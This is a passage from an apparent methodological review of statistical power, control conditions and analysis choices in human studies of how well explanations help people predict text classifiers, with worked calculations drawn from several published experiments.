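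To estimate power, they measured how much ratings varied between people and between items in several large rating datasets. They then simulated many experiments with the same variation and a known difference between the systems, and counted how often a statistical test detected that difference. With the variation seen in most of the datasets, an experiment with three raters and 100 items had too little power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale took ten or more raters per item.

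Comparisons between models had similar problems, although they involve no human participants. The popular benchmark SST-2 tests classifiers on 1,821 sentences from film reviews. Card and colleagues estimated that a new classifier would have to beat the best existing one by about 1 percentage point for the comparison to be well powered, but papers claimed an average improvement of 0.57 points on this benchmark. A test with 20 reviews and ten people per arm is much less precise.

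More recent figures come from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 82 studies where people evaluated explanations of medical AI systems. The average study had 34.5 participants, though this includes interview studies that were not meant to measure small differences. Among the quantitative studies, 21 (51%) had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed sample size as a limitation.

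Most of the participants had medical training, which makes them hard to recruit, but the calculation is the same as for crowdworkers. With 16 people in two arms of eight, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 1.5 standard deviations. With 34 people in two arms, it is about one standard deviation, or 12 points if scores vary as much as in the middle column of the sample-size table. Studies that compare each person's scores across conditions can often detect smaller differences with the same number of participants.

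A few researchers do calculate the sample size first. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could stop people from reading too much into explanations of a credit-scoring model. The study used two kinds of explanation, each in three conditions: the explanation alone, a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a chatbot that also offered a second explanation to fill the gap. Participants then answered ten questions without the chatbot. For some questions, the right answer was that the explanation didn't contain the information.

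Before recruiting anyone, the researchers chose a sample size that would give them 80% power to detect a "medium" effect by a common statistical convention. For three evenly spaced conditions, that is a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the best and the worst. They calculated that they needed 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total. They recruited 320 and kept 316 after excluding those who failed attention checks. They also adjusted their p-values for the three pairwise comparisons within each kind of explanation.

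Their study found significant differences in overall accuracy for every pair, ranging from 9 to 32 points. The effects were large, perhaps because participants had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Explanations of a text classifier may have much smaller effects. With 53 people per arm and a standard deviation of 12 points, a simulation study could reliably detect a difference of about 6.6 points between two arms, before any correction for multiple comparisons. It could easily miss a gain of 5 points, which is roughly what Schuff and colleagues estimated for highlights.

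## Separating variation between people from variation between test items

The standard deviation in the sample-size formula reflects both differences in people's ability to predict a classifier and luck, which partly determines everyone's score on a short test. A longer test reduces the effect of luck but not the differences between people, so the size of each determines whether researchers should add test items or recruit more participants. The items also add variation, because explanations may help people with some texts and not with others.

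### Skill and luck

Suppose a participant would get a share p of the items right on an endless test. On a test of m items, luck makes the score vary around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/m, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If people's long-run accuracies also differ, with a standard deviation of σ_b, the variance of the scores in one arm is

σ_s² = σ_b² + p(1 − p)/m

where p is now the average accuracy. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, give the general form of this equation for experiments in which each person completes many trials. The version here is slightly too large, by about 2% in the first row of the table below.

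The table shows how many people each arm needs for 80% power to detect a 5-point difference if average accuracy is 70% and the between-person standard deviation is 8 points.

| Test items | Variance from skill | Variance from luck | SD of scores | People per arm | Predictions per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | 105 | 13.0 | 106 | 2,120 |
| 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 10.8 | 73 | 2,920 |
| 100 | 64 | 21 | 9.2 | 53 | 5,300 |
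| No limit | 64 | 0 | 8.0 | 40 | |

Lengthening the test from 20 items to 40 reduces the number of people needed per arm by 33. Adding another 60 items reduces it by only 20 more, and each arm needs at least about 40 people however long the test is.

The standard deviation of 8 points between people is an assumption, but a reasonable one for the film-review study by Pruthi and colleagues. It gives a total standard deviation of 13 points on a 20-item test, in the middle of the range of 10 to 16 that the published p-values suggest. If the standard deviation between people were 12 points, a 20-item test would require 156 people per arm, and even a test with unlimited items would require 90.

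### When to add items and when to add people

In this example, skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores when the test has about 33 items, which is p(1 − p)/σ_b². Adding items helps a lot on a shorter test, where luck contributes more than skill, but does little on a much longer one.

Using many people and very short tests minimizes the number of predictions needed, as the last column of the table suggests, but it adds reading time because each new participant also has to go through the learning phase. If that phase has L examples and each takes as long as a test item, total reading time is lowest when m = √(L × p(1 − p)) / σ_b. This gives about 36 test items after 40 learning examples, and 23 after 16. The exact number isn't critical. With 40 learning examples, using 36 test items instead of 20 reduces total reading by only about 8%.

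Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalyzed a gambling experiment in which 504 people each made 100 choices between good and bad decks of cards. When they drew smaller samples from these data, increasing the number of choices per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but increasing it from 40 to 100 made little further difference. Where people differ a great deal, extra trials can add almost no power. In simulations of an audiovisual illusion, reported in *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, going from 10 trials per person to 1,000 had no effect on power.

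In *How Many Participants?*, Jeff Miller (2023) kept the total number of trials fixed and varied how many people shared them. For 14 of 19 effects on reaction time, testing many people with few trials each gave more power than testing few people with many trials each. The reverse was true for only one effect. Practice explains some of the differences. For example, an effect of related words on reading speed reached full size only after 10 to 20 trials. A simulation study can have a similar problem if participants need a few items to get used to the task.

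### Why 190 answers may be worth only 57

Hase and Bansal collected 190 responses on text with LIME explanations, probably from only about four people who gave around 48 responses each. Someone who has misunderstood the classifier will get many items wrong for the same reason, so a 48th answer from that person adds less information than a first answer from someone new.

The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how serious this is. It is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between people. Ignoring it makes the variance of an average too small by a factor called the design effect:

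design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 48 answers per person and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.35, so 190 answers are about as informative as 57 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, treating all 190 as independent would give a 95% interval of about ±6.5 points, but the correct interval is about ±12.

A between-person standard deviation of 8 points corresponds to ρ = 0.03, which would make the 190 answers equivalent to about 78 independent ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which applies the same formula to students in seminar groups, gives a usual range of 0 to 0.20 for ρ. At 0.20, the 190 answers would be equivalent to only 18 independent ones.

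The same formula shows how much dependence could weaken the evidence for the loss with LIME that Schoenegger and colleagues found. They treated 18 pairs of predictions from each of twelve people as independent and got a p-value of .006, which corresponds to a change of about 2.75 standard errors. Because they measured changes, the relevant ρ describes how much people differ in their change, not in their overall skill. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.85 and the p-value rises to about .04, which would no longer be significant after a correction for the three explanation methods. If ρ is 0.10, the p-value is about .09, which isn't significant even without a correction.

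The same mistake can occur wherever answers come in groups. In reading tests for language models, several questions often share a passage. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring this on one popular test made the standard error three times too small. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), which compares two interfaces with ten people each, avoids the mistake. The study recorded 238 task times, but its main test treats the 20 participants as the independent units because the researchers assigned people rather than tasks to an interface.

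### Test items are also a sample

Researchers usually want to know whether explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs on film reviews in general, not just on the 20 in the test. The reviews are then a sample, as the participants are. In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticized colleagues who drew conclusions about a whole language from a few words while accounting only for variation between people. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that accounted only for variation between people, or only for variation between items, produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

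The danger is greatest when each condition has its own items, because one set may be easier. If every condition uses the same reviews, differences in difficulty cancel out. Schuurman (2011) summarizes a reply to Clark which holds that a by-participant analysis is enough when researchers have carefully matched or counterbalanced the items.

Sharing items doesn't solve the whole problem, because explanations may help more with some reviews than with others. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, accuracy rose for the "Pretty much sucks" sentence but not for the "bittersweet" one, although with so few responses the difference could be due to chance.

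Suppose the true benefit varies between items with a standard deviation of τ. For two arms of n people who all see the same m items, the standard error of the difference is then given by

SE² = 2σ_s²/n + τ²/m

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) derives this in a more general form. Recruiting more people shrinks the first term but not the second. If τ is 10 points and the test has 20 items, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points, however many people take part. A true difference of 5 points would then have at most about a 60% chance of reaching significance. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) describes this upper limit on power and shows that it can be low when there are few items.

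Adding items raises the maximum power the study can reach. With the same τ, reaching 80% power would take about 340 people per arm with 40 items, but 78 with 100 items. Test length therefore matters more than the first table suggests if the aim is to generalize to new texts. Psychologists have often neglected this. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

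Hase and Bansal gave everyone the same items, which kept their groups comparable but limited the number of texts covered. Two people who answer the same 32 items cover 32 texts, while two people with separate lists of 32 would cover 64.

As a compromise, Judd and colleagues suggest splitting participants into groups and giving each group its own items. If 30 people can each answer 15 items, three groups of ten can cover 45 items instead of 15 without anyone doing more work. In a study with several arms, each set of items should go to people in every arm, so that differences in item difficulty still cancel out between arms.

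### Three ways to analyze the answers

The simplest analysis calculates one score per participant and compares the arms with a t-test. Each person counts once, so this handles the dependence between answers from the same person. It does not account for the choice of items, so the result describes how other people would do on the same reviews. This is a legitimate use of the test as long as researchers don't present the result as a finding about film reviews in general.

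Hase and Bansal used a block bootstrap, which can account for the sampling of both participants and test items. The method draws participants at random from those in a condition, putting each one back before the next draw, and does the same with the items. It then calculates the change in accuracy in the resulting data. The whole process is repeated many times, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the original estimate is.

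With about four tests per condition, this is a rough guide. Four people can produce only 35 different groups of four, and one draw in 64 consists of the same person four times. The resampled averages also vary too little, which makes the part of the standard error that comes from people about 13% too small. The method also doesn't widen the interval to account for how imprecisely four people show the spread in a population. For an average of four scores, a t-test would use a multiplier of 3.18 instead of the 1.96 used for a large study. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests using a related method for grouped data produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%, even with 11 to 20 groups.

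Resampling people and items at the same time has the opposite flaw, because it counts the random variation in individual answers two or three times. The two errors partly offset each other, so Hase and Bansal's intervals could be somewhat too narrow or too wide.

A mixed-effects model uses every answer and estimates the different kinds of variation directly. For a study with an explanation arm and a control arm, it could have this form:

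log-odds that person i gets item j right = β₀ + β₁x_i + u_i + v_j + w_j x_i

Here x_i is 1 if person i saw explanations and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the average effect of explanations. The other terms describe variation around that average:

- u_i is how much better or worse person i is than average.
- v_j is how easy item j is.
- w_j is how much more or less explanations help with item j than with other items.

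Researchers often leave out terms like w_j and keep only those for overall differences between people and between items. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found in simulations that this can greatly increase the number of false positives. In a before-and-after study, the model also needs a term for how much each person's accuracy changes. But including the right terms doesn't make up for a small sample, because four people are too few to estimate the variation between people well.

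Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend mixed-effects models for studies in which people rate computer-generated text. They simulated experiments with 3 or 10 raters per item and 50 to 500 items. Models that treated ratings as ordered categories always had more power than models that treated the gap between 1 and 2 as equal to the gap between 5 and 6. With 50 items, the ordered-category models did about as well as the others did with 100. This applies to ratings of explanations on a seven-point scale, but not to predictions, which are either right or wrong. Howcroft and Rieser also point out that clearer instructions and training reduce variation between raters, and the same may be true of people predicting a classifier's output.

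### An analysis without a term for people

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to guess whether a classifier would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. They found no significant effect of explanations on simulation accuracy. They divided the roughly 25 people in each arm among five cohorts with different test reviews, so that the conclusions would not depend on a handful of texts. Each person made 30 guesses.

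The mixed-effects model printed in the paper has one random term, for the cohort, which allows for one cohort's reviews being harder than another's. It does not allow for differences in skill between people in the same cohort, or for explanations that help more with some reviews than with others. If the researchers fitted the model to single guesses, it treated each person's 30 guesses as independent after accounting for the cohort. With ρ = 0.05, the standard errors would then be too small by a factor of about 1.6. If they fitted it to each person's average, the missing term for people would do no harm.

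A rough calculation suggests that the published intervals include almost no variation in skill between people. With 25 people per arm, 30 guesses each and accuracy around 55%, chance alone would give a 95% interval of about ±5 points for the difference between two arms. Most of the published intervals for simulation accuracy are between ±4.4 and ±5.5 points. Differences in skill may have been small, since people did only slightly better than guessing. But if skill had a standard deviation of 8 points, the intervals should have been about ±6.7 points, and the null result rules out less than it appears to.

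### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can remove much of the variation between people by measuring each person with and without explanations. Someone who is generally good at the task scores well both times, so their skill cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. The remaining variation comes from luck on both tests and any differences in how much people benefit.

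In the earlier example with 20 test items, a study with two separate arms needed 212 people in total to detect a difference of 5 points. Suppose instead that everyone takes the test twice and that the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of the change in score is then 5² + 2 × 105 = 235, and the study needs about 74 people. If participants see the same items both times, they will probably repeat many of their answers, which also removes some of the chance variation. If they change only a quarter of their answers, about 47 people are enough.

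These reductions in sample size are similar to those in other fields. For experiments on how workers respond to higher pay, *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) estimates that using separate groups requires four to eight times as many people as testing each person under both conditions. The advantage depends on how strongly people's two scores are correlated, and short tests weaken that correlation because luck makes up much of each score.

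Considering only variance, the before-and-after design is clearly better for testing whether a method helps at all, although taking a test twice can change people's scores for reasons unrelated to the explanations. The design is less helpful for comparing two methods if each person sees only one of them. In Hase and Bansal's study, the difference between LIME and anchor rules on text has a standard error of about 6.9 points if the two estimates are independent, compared with just under 5 for each method alone. The study could reliably detect a difference between the methods only if it was about 19 points or more.

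## Checking what the explanations were compared with

More participants can't make up for a missing or flawed comparison. Pruthi and colleagues gave every participant highlights of some kind, so their human study can't show whether having explanations is better than having none. Hase and Bansal tested people without explanations, but always before testing the same people with them, so practice could account for some of any gain.

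### Four comparisons and their questions

| Explanations compared with | Question | What a difference leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Does adding an explanation help? | People may have learned from its content, or just paid more attention to the examples |
| Random highlights | Does it matter which words the highlights mark? | Real highlights may help, or random ones may do harm |
| A plausible explanation with no useful information | Does the content help, beyond the effect of having something extra to read? | The explanation may still be no better than none |
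| Another explanation method | Which method is better? | Both methods may help, or both may do harm |

Suppose people score 62% with no explanations, 65% with empty ones and 70% with LIME. People score 8 points higher with LIME than with no explanations, but they would have gained 3 of those points from any text that looked like an explanation. Without the group that saw empty explanations, researchers would attribute all 8 points to LIME.

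### The missing arm in the film-review study

When Pruthi and colleagues used models as students, they included both a no-explanation control and a random-explanation control, but their human study had only the random one. The three arms of the human study averaged between 68% and 75%, with random highlights at the top. We don't know what people would have scored with no highlights, so all three kinds of highlight could have raised scores (if that baseline were 60%, for example) or lowered them (if it were 80%).

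The higher score with random highlights could easily be due to chance. Assuming ten people per arm, the published p-values imply 95% intervals for the difference in score of about −2 to +14 points for random highlights minus attention, and about −8 to +22 points for random highlights minus LIME.

Real highlights may also have misled people. Pruthi and colleagues noticed in a few examples that attention tends to highlight the phrases that convey a review's sentiment. Someone who keeps seeing phrases like "poorly acted" highlighted may conclude that the classifier classifies reviews much as a person would, and start predicting the true label. Random highlights on words like "the" would not encourage this strategy, which scores 50% on an error-balanced test.

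People may also have ignored the highlights. If they ignored only the random ones, which are easy to dismiss as meaningless, that arm was in effect the missing no-explanation control, and its higher score would again suggest that real highlights did harm. If they ignored all the highlights, the three arms were in effect the same, and any difference was due to chance.

A larger study with a no-explanation arm could distinguish most of these possibilities:

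| What happened | Scores to expect in the larger study |
|---|---|
| The gap was chance, or people ignored all highlights | All the arms score about the same |
| Real highlights misled people | No explanation and random highlights both beat real highlights, mainly on reviews the classifier got wrong |
| Random highlights made people read more carefully | Random highlights beat no explanation |

Scores alone can't show whether participants ignored the highlights. Researchers could check by asking them, after the learning phase, to pick out the words they remember seeing highlighted.

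### Practice and luck in before-and-after tests

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in their forward test is due "only to the addition of explanations". In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a study of explanations for image classifiers, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that participants always took the test first without explanations and then with them. By the second round of the forward test, participants had studied the 16 examples twice, knew how the test worked and had already thought about every item. Ten of the 39 sessions were also with people who had already completed the whole procedure with another method. Practice could therefore improve scores even if the explanations didn't help, and tiredness could hide a real benefit.

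If practice raised scores, it should have raised them for all five methods. In the published results for the forward test, the changes ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 points and averaged +0.2, so there is little sign of a general gain. In the counterfactual test, scores rose for all five methods, by 2.5 to 9.5 points, with an average of 6.1. The explanations may all have helped in that test, because participants could see them while predicting, but practice from a second attempt at the same items could produce the same pattern.

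This matters most for Prototype explanations, which had the only significant gain in the counterfactual test. Their gain of 9.5 points was about 4 points above the average for the other four methods, and that difference is smaller than its standard error.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unlucky first scores to improve on a second try, is a different problem. In the earlier example of a 20-item test with an average of 70% and a between-person standard deviation of 8 points, skill accounts for 64 of the 169 units of variance, or 38%. Someone who scores 55%, 15 points below average, should therefore score only about 6 points below average (0.38 × 15) on a new test of the same kind, a gain of 9 points without any help. A group that starts 5 points below average would gain about 3 points. The effect is smaller when people see the same items again, because they repeat many of their answers.

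Hase and Bansal checked the starting scores of the groups that gained most. They also estimated each group's starting accuracy with a statistical model that pulls low averages toward the overall average, so a group that began badly had to improve more before the improvement counted as a gain. Both steps are reasonable precautions against regression to the mean, but neither accounts for practice, which can raise everyone's score whatever their starting score.

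Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list the lack of an adequate control group first in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. They point out that scores can change simply because people repeat a task, and they advise researchers to present their conclusions as tentative if they can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of time.

The solution is an arm that takes the test twice without ever seeing explanations. These participants would study the 16 examples, predict the outputs, study the same examples again, and predict again. The effect of explanations is then

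effect = (gain with explanations) − (gain without explanations)

If people gain 6 points with explanations and 4 without, the explanations added 2. Practice, tiredness and regression to the mean affect both arms about equally, so they cancel out.

Adding a control arm means recruiting many more participants. In the earlier example where people change a quarter of their answers, a before-and-after study needed about 47 people to detect a gain of 5 points. With a control arm of equal size it needs about 172, because researchers have to estimate two gains and subtract one from the other. That is still fewer than the 212 needed to compare two separate groups that take the test once. A study of several methods can also use the same control arm for all of them.

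Colin and colleagues showed each participant only one condition. They consider it an advantage of this design that researchers can test a new method later and compare it with the old results. This saves money, but it assumes that the later participants resemble the earlier ones. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend recruiting the treatment and control groups at the same time and assigning people to them at random.

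### Explanations with no information in them

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but tells the reader nothing useful. The idea comes from a psychology experiment published in 1978, in which people often granted small favors when the request came with an excuse that contained no real reason. In a study of AI explanations, a placebic arm shows how much people gain just from having something extra to read.

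Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used placebic explanations in a chess experiment. Online workers practiced on up to ten puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins, and then took a five-puzzle test without help. When they made a wrong move in practice, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw an "actionable" one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

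The practice section began with 30 people in the no-explanation group, 36 in the placebic group and 42 in the actionable group. The researchers then removed attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left test results from 20, 25 and 25 people. This filter removed about 44% of the test attempts in every group, so it probably didn't favor any of them.

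Scores rewarded speed and few moves:

| Group | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = .024). That advantage disappeared on the test, where nobody had help. There, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = .024) but not significantly better than the no-explanation group. If the researchers treated the same person's results on several puzzles as independent, these p-values are too low.

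Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, repeated the comparison with a larger sample and a less familiar task. They asked 189 people, 63 per group, to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim US Social Security. Everyone practiced on ten scenarios and saw the correct age after each. A placebic explanation might add that "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", which the participant already knew from the answer. An actionable explanation gave a reason that applied to other cases, for example that people with long lifespans should file later to get higher monthly payments.

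On ten new scenarios shown without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years in the actionable group, 2.87 in the no-explanation group and 3.05 in the placebic group. The actionable group's error was significantly lower than the placebic group's (p = .0025), but not significantly lower than the no-explanation group's (p = .073). The actionable group also earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The bonus for each choice fell to zero once the error reached four years, so very large errors affected bonuses less than they affected the average error.

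Empty explanations did not improve test scores in either experiment, which suggests that extra attention contributes little in tasks like these. The gain with actionable explanations more likely came from their content. But both experiments tested explanations that people had written to teach a general rule, and a list of highlighted words may be much harder to learn from.

A placebic control can also show where a rise in confidence comes from. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked language models to judge energy forecasts with and without written explanations. The explanations raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and the placebic control showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content. People might react differently from language models.

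Random highlights are a poor substitute for a placebo because they can mislead. A placebic sentence is true but useless, whereas a highlight on "the" implies, usually wrongly, that the word influenced the classifier. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading or false explanations generally inappropriate as a baseline. For a film-review classifier, a closer equivalent would be to highlight words from a standard list of positive and negative terms without consulting the classifier. These highlights would look sensible, and if people learned no more from LIME's highlights than from these, LIME's information about the classifier would have added nothing they could use.

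### Giving each arm the same amount to study

A control arm isolates the effect of explanations only if everything else is the same across arms. All arms should normally study the same examples, but the time spent on each text can still differ because explanations take time to read. If people work at their own pace, those with explanations may spend longer on each example and learn more from the text itself. If everyone gets the same fixed time, those with explanations have less time for the text.

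Researchers can therefore give both arms the same number of examples with no time limit, which tests whether explanations add anything to a given set of examples, or give them equal time, which tests whether explanations are a good use of that time. With equal time, the fairest control may be an arm that studies extra examples instead of explanations. Hase and Bansal kept the number of examples equal and let people read at their own pace, but noted that one could control reading time instead. Recording how long each person spends would at least show whether study time differed between the arms.

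In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment each time the assistant gave an explanation. The no-explanation group was therefore interrupted less often, and speed counted toward the score. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that this is one reason explanations did not show a clearer advantage over no explanations.

The amount each explanation shows also matters when comparing methods. In their experiments with model students, Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top 10% of words from each method, so that every method passed on the same quantity of information. In Hase and Bansal's study, a LIME explanation listed five words with their weights, an anchor rule could consist of one word, and the Composite method combined four explanations, so differences in the methods' results could be partly due to how much each one showed.

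Colin and colleagues would not want researchers to even out such differences completely. They argue that complexity is an important property of an explanation, and that simplifying some methods for a study makes the comparison unfair. Both approaches are defensible, because equal highlighting tests which method picks the most useful words, while the normal format tests what people would get from a method in actual use.

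The people in each arm should also be comparable. Hase and Bansal assigned participants at random until each combination of method and dataset had at least three complete tests, then assigned everyone who remained to the Composite method. Later recruits may differ from earlier ones, so comparisons with Composite are slightly less reliable than the others.

### When only one method beats the control

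To compare two explanation methods, A and B, researchers have to estimate the difference between them and test it. If A does significantly better than the control and B does not, the study may still contain almost no evidence that A is better than B, because A could be just above the threshold for significance and B just below it. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* that even a large gap in p-values can mean little.

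Readers could easily draw several conclusions of this kind from Hase and Bansal's results. LIME's gain was significant only on tabular data, where no other method had a significant gain, and Prototype's gain was significant only in the counterfactual test. The table shows a direct test of each difference, based on the published confidence intervals and treating the estimates as independent.

| Possible conclusion | Difference in points | Standard error | p |
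|---|---|---|---|
| LIME helps more than anchor rules on tabular data | 6.2 | 6.3 | .32 |
| LIME helps more on tabular data than on text | 10.3 | 6.7 | .12 |
| Prototype helps more in the counterfactual test than in the forward test | 12.2 | 6.6 | .06 |

None of the differences is significant. Hase and Bansal suggest that a method that works on one type of data may not work as well on another. That is plausible, but their study doesn't establish it for LIME.

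*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) has a more extreme example, in which two identical experiments give p = 0.2 and p = 0.005. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.53. The standard error of that difference is √2, or about 1.41, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Most readers would still dismiss the first result and trust the second.

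The mistake is common in published research. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011), examined 513 articles from leading journals. Researchers could have made the mistake in 157 of them and did so in 79. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found no improvement in neuroscience a decade later.

In the Social Security experiment, actionable explanations significantly reduced errors compared with placebic (empty) explanations but not compared with no explanation. This does not show that placebic explanations are worse than none. The advantage of actionable explanations was 0.53 years over placebic ones and 0.35 years over none. The 0.18-year difference is the gap between the placebic and no-explanation groups, which was not significant (p = .47). An equivalence test by Shymanski and colleagues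 also indicated that these two groups differed by less than half a year.

The same check applies to the study of detectors of machine-written text, where accuracy fell significantly with LIME (p = .006) but did not change significantly with SHAP (p = .551). Accuracy was 12 points lower with LIME than with SHAP. If all predictions were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 5 points and p would be about .02. With the modest dependence between one person's answers assumed earlier (ρ = 0.05), p would be about .08. The study therefore gives some evidence that LIME is worse than SHAP for this task, but less than a reader might infer from the two separate p-values.

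## Asking whether a few dozen examples can teach people the model

More participants and a better control arm won't help if people can't learn how the classifier behaves from the examples they see. They may fail to learn because they label the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier, forget what they noticed, never see an example that tests their guess, or face a rule too complex to work out. The evidence on small training sets is mixed. In one study, people learned to predict an image classifier from 15 pictures. In another, people saw a text classifier's output for about 225 inputs each and still did little better than guessing, although some had learned enough to manipulate it.

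### When people answer with the true label

Anyone who reads a film review forms an opinion about whether it is positive, and can give that opinion as their prediction of the classifier's output. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that such preconceptions make people worse at simulating a model, especially when its outputs differ from the true labels on only a few items.

On an error-balanced sample, where the classifier is wrong on half of the items, this strategy scores only 50%. Hase and Bansal also balanced the two classes within each half, so answering "positive" every time scores 50% too. They used a screening test to check that participants understood the balancing.

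Colin and colleagues, who balanced images in the same way, write that any score above 50% "reflects a certain understanding of the rules used by the model". This is true only if people label both halves of the sample equally well. Let r be the share of items that people label correctly among those the classifier got right, and w the share they label correctly among those it got wrong. With two classes, a person who ignores the classifier matches it whenever both are right or both are wrong:

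simulation accuracy = [r + (1 − w)] / 2 = 50% + (r − w) / 2

Texts that mislead a classifier may mislead readers too. Pruthi and colleagues print a review saying that critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring" before adding that "they couldn't be more wrong". A classifier or a hurried reader could easily label this review negative. Suppose the classifier got half the items wrong, and people correctly label 95% of the items it got right but only 55% of its errors. They would then match its output 70% of the time without having learned anything about it.

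The average scores in the film-review study, 68% to 75%, would require a gap of 36 to 50 points between r and w. That is a large gap for full-length reviews, which most people can label without much trouble, so participants may well have learned something about the classifier, but we can't tell from the scores alone. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants averaged 69.7% across text and tabular data before they saw any explanations. They had already studied 16 examples with outputs, so we don't know how much of this score came from the examples and how much from their own judgment of the items. Some LLM simulators score above 0.7 before seeing any examples.

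Researchers could measure how much people's own judgment contributes by including a group that takes the test without a learning phase. They can also score matches with the true class and matches with the model's prediction separately. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for bird recognition, did this. With only two classes, the equivalent is to report accuracy separately for the items the classifier got right and the items it got wrong. People who are learning the classifier should get better at predicting its errors. A third option is to have other readers label the candidate items first and keep only those that nearly everyone labels correctly. Both r and w are then close to 100%, and a person who ignores the classifier again scores about 50%.

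Error balancing also changes what the test measures. The film-review classifier was wrong on 6.5% of ordinary reviews, so in a balanced sample its errors have about 14 times as much weight relative to its correct outputs as they do in ordinary use. Someone who predicts 90% of its correct outputs and 50% of its errors scores 70% on the balanced test but would score 87% on ordinary reviews. The balanced test is useful for measuring whether people can tell where a classifier fails, but less useful for measuring how well they would predict its outputs in ordinary use.

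### A test with the explanations in view

Sun and colleagues found higher simulation accuracy with explanations based on concepts. They used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, selected so that every classifier in the comparison was right on 80% to 90% of them. A participant who labeled every text correctly would therefore have had a simulation accuracy of 80% to 90%.

The 24 participants first answered without an explanation and then with one. The table shows how often they matched the classifier. ECO-Concept is the researchers' own method, and the other three are existing methods that also group parts of a text into concepts.

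| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

With three answers to each question, 98.3% is 59 correct answers out of 60. The explanations showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, so participants could often read the output from the contributions.

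Another of the researchers' tests suggests that people didn't need to understand the concepts to predict the model's output. Participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that didn't belong to the same concept as the others. For ProtoTEx's beer concepts, they succeeded only half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet people with ProtoTEx explanations correctly predicted the output for 95% of the beer reviews. The gains in prediction don't conflict with the null results in other studies, because participants never had to apply what they had learned to a text without an explanation.

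### What people can take from 40 examples

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had noticed, and other researchers have tried to make remembering easier. Colin and colleagues left the training images from the current session on the screen during the test. Arora and colleagues showed one test review after every two training reviews, so that people could apply an idea soon after forming it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of a classifier for time-series plots, participants guessed the output for each training plot and then saw the real one, which gave them a chance to correct a wrong idea before the test. None of these studies compared groups with and without the memory aid, so we can't tell how much forgetting lowers scores.

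Even a participant who remembers every learning example could lack the ones needed to test a guess about the classifier. Suppose a participant suspects that the classifier outputs "negative" whenever a review mentions boredom, and that 5% of reviews do so. A set of 40 learning examples contains two such reviews on average, but 13% of sets contain none. With 16 examples, 44% of sets contain none. The most informative examples are rarer still. If one review in 100 mentions boredom only to deny it, two-thirds of sets of 40 contain no such review.

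The rule may also be too complex to infer from so few examples. In a two-class task, each output has only two possible values, so identifying one rule among N takes at least log₂ N examples. If there are 32 plausible rules, five well-chosen examples can be enough. If the output depends on ten words out of a vocabulary of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, and even a perfect learner needs at least 78 examples to identify the right one.

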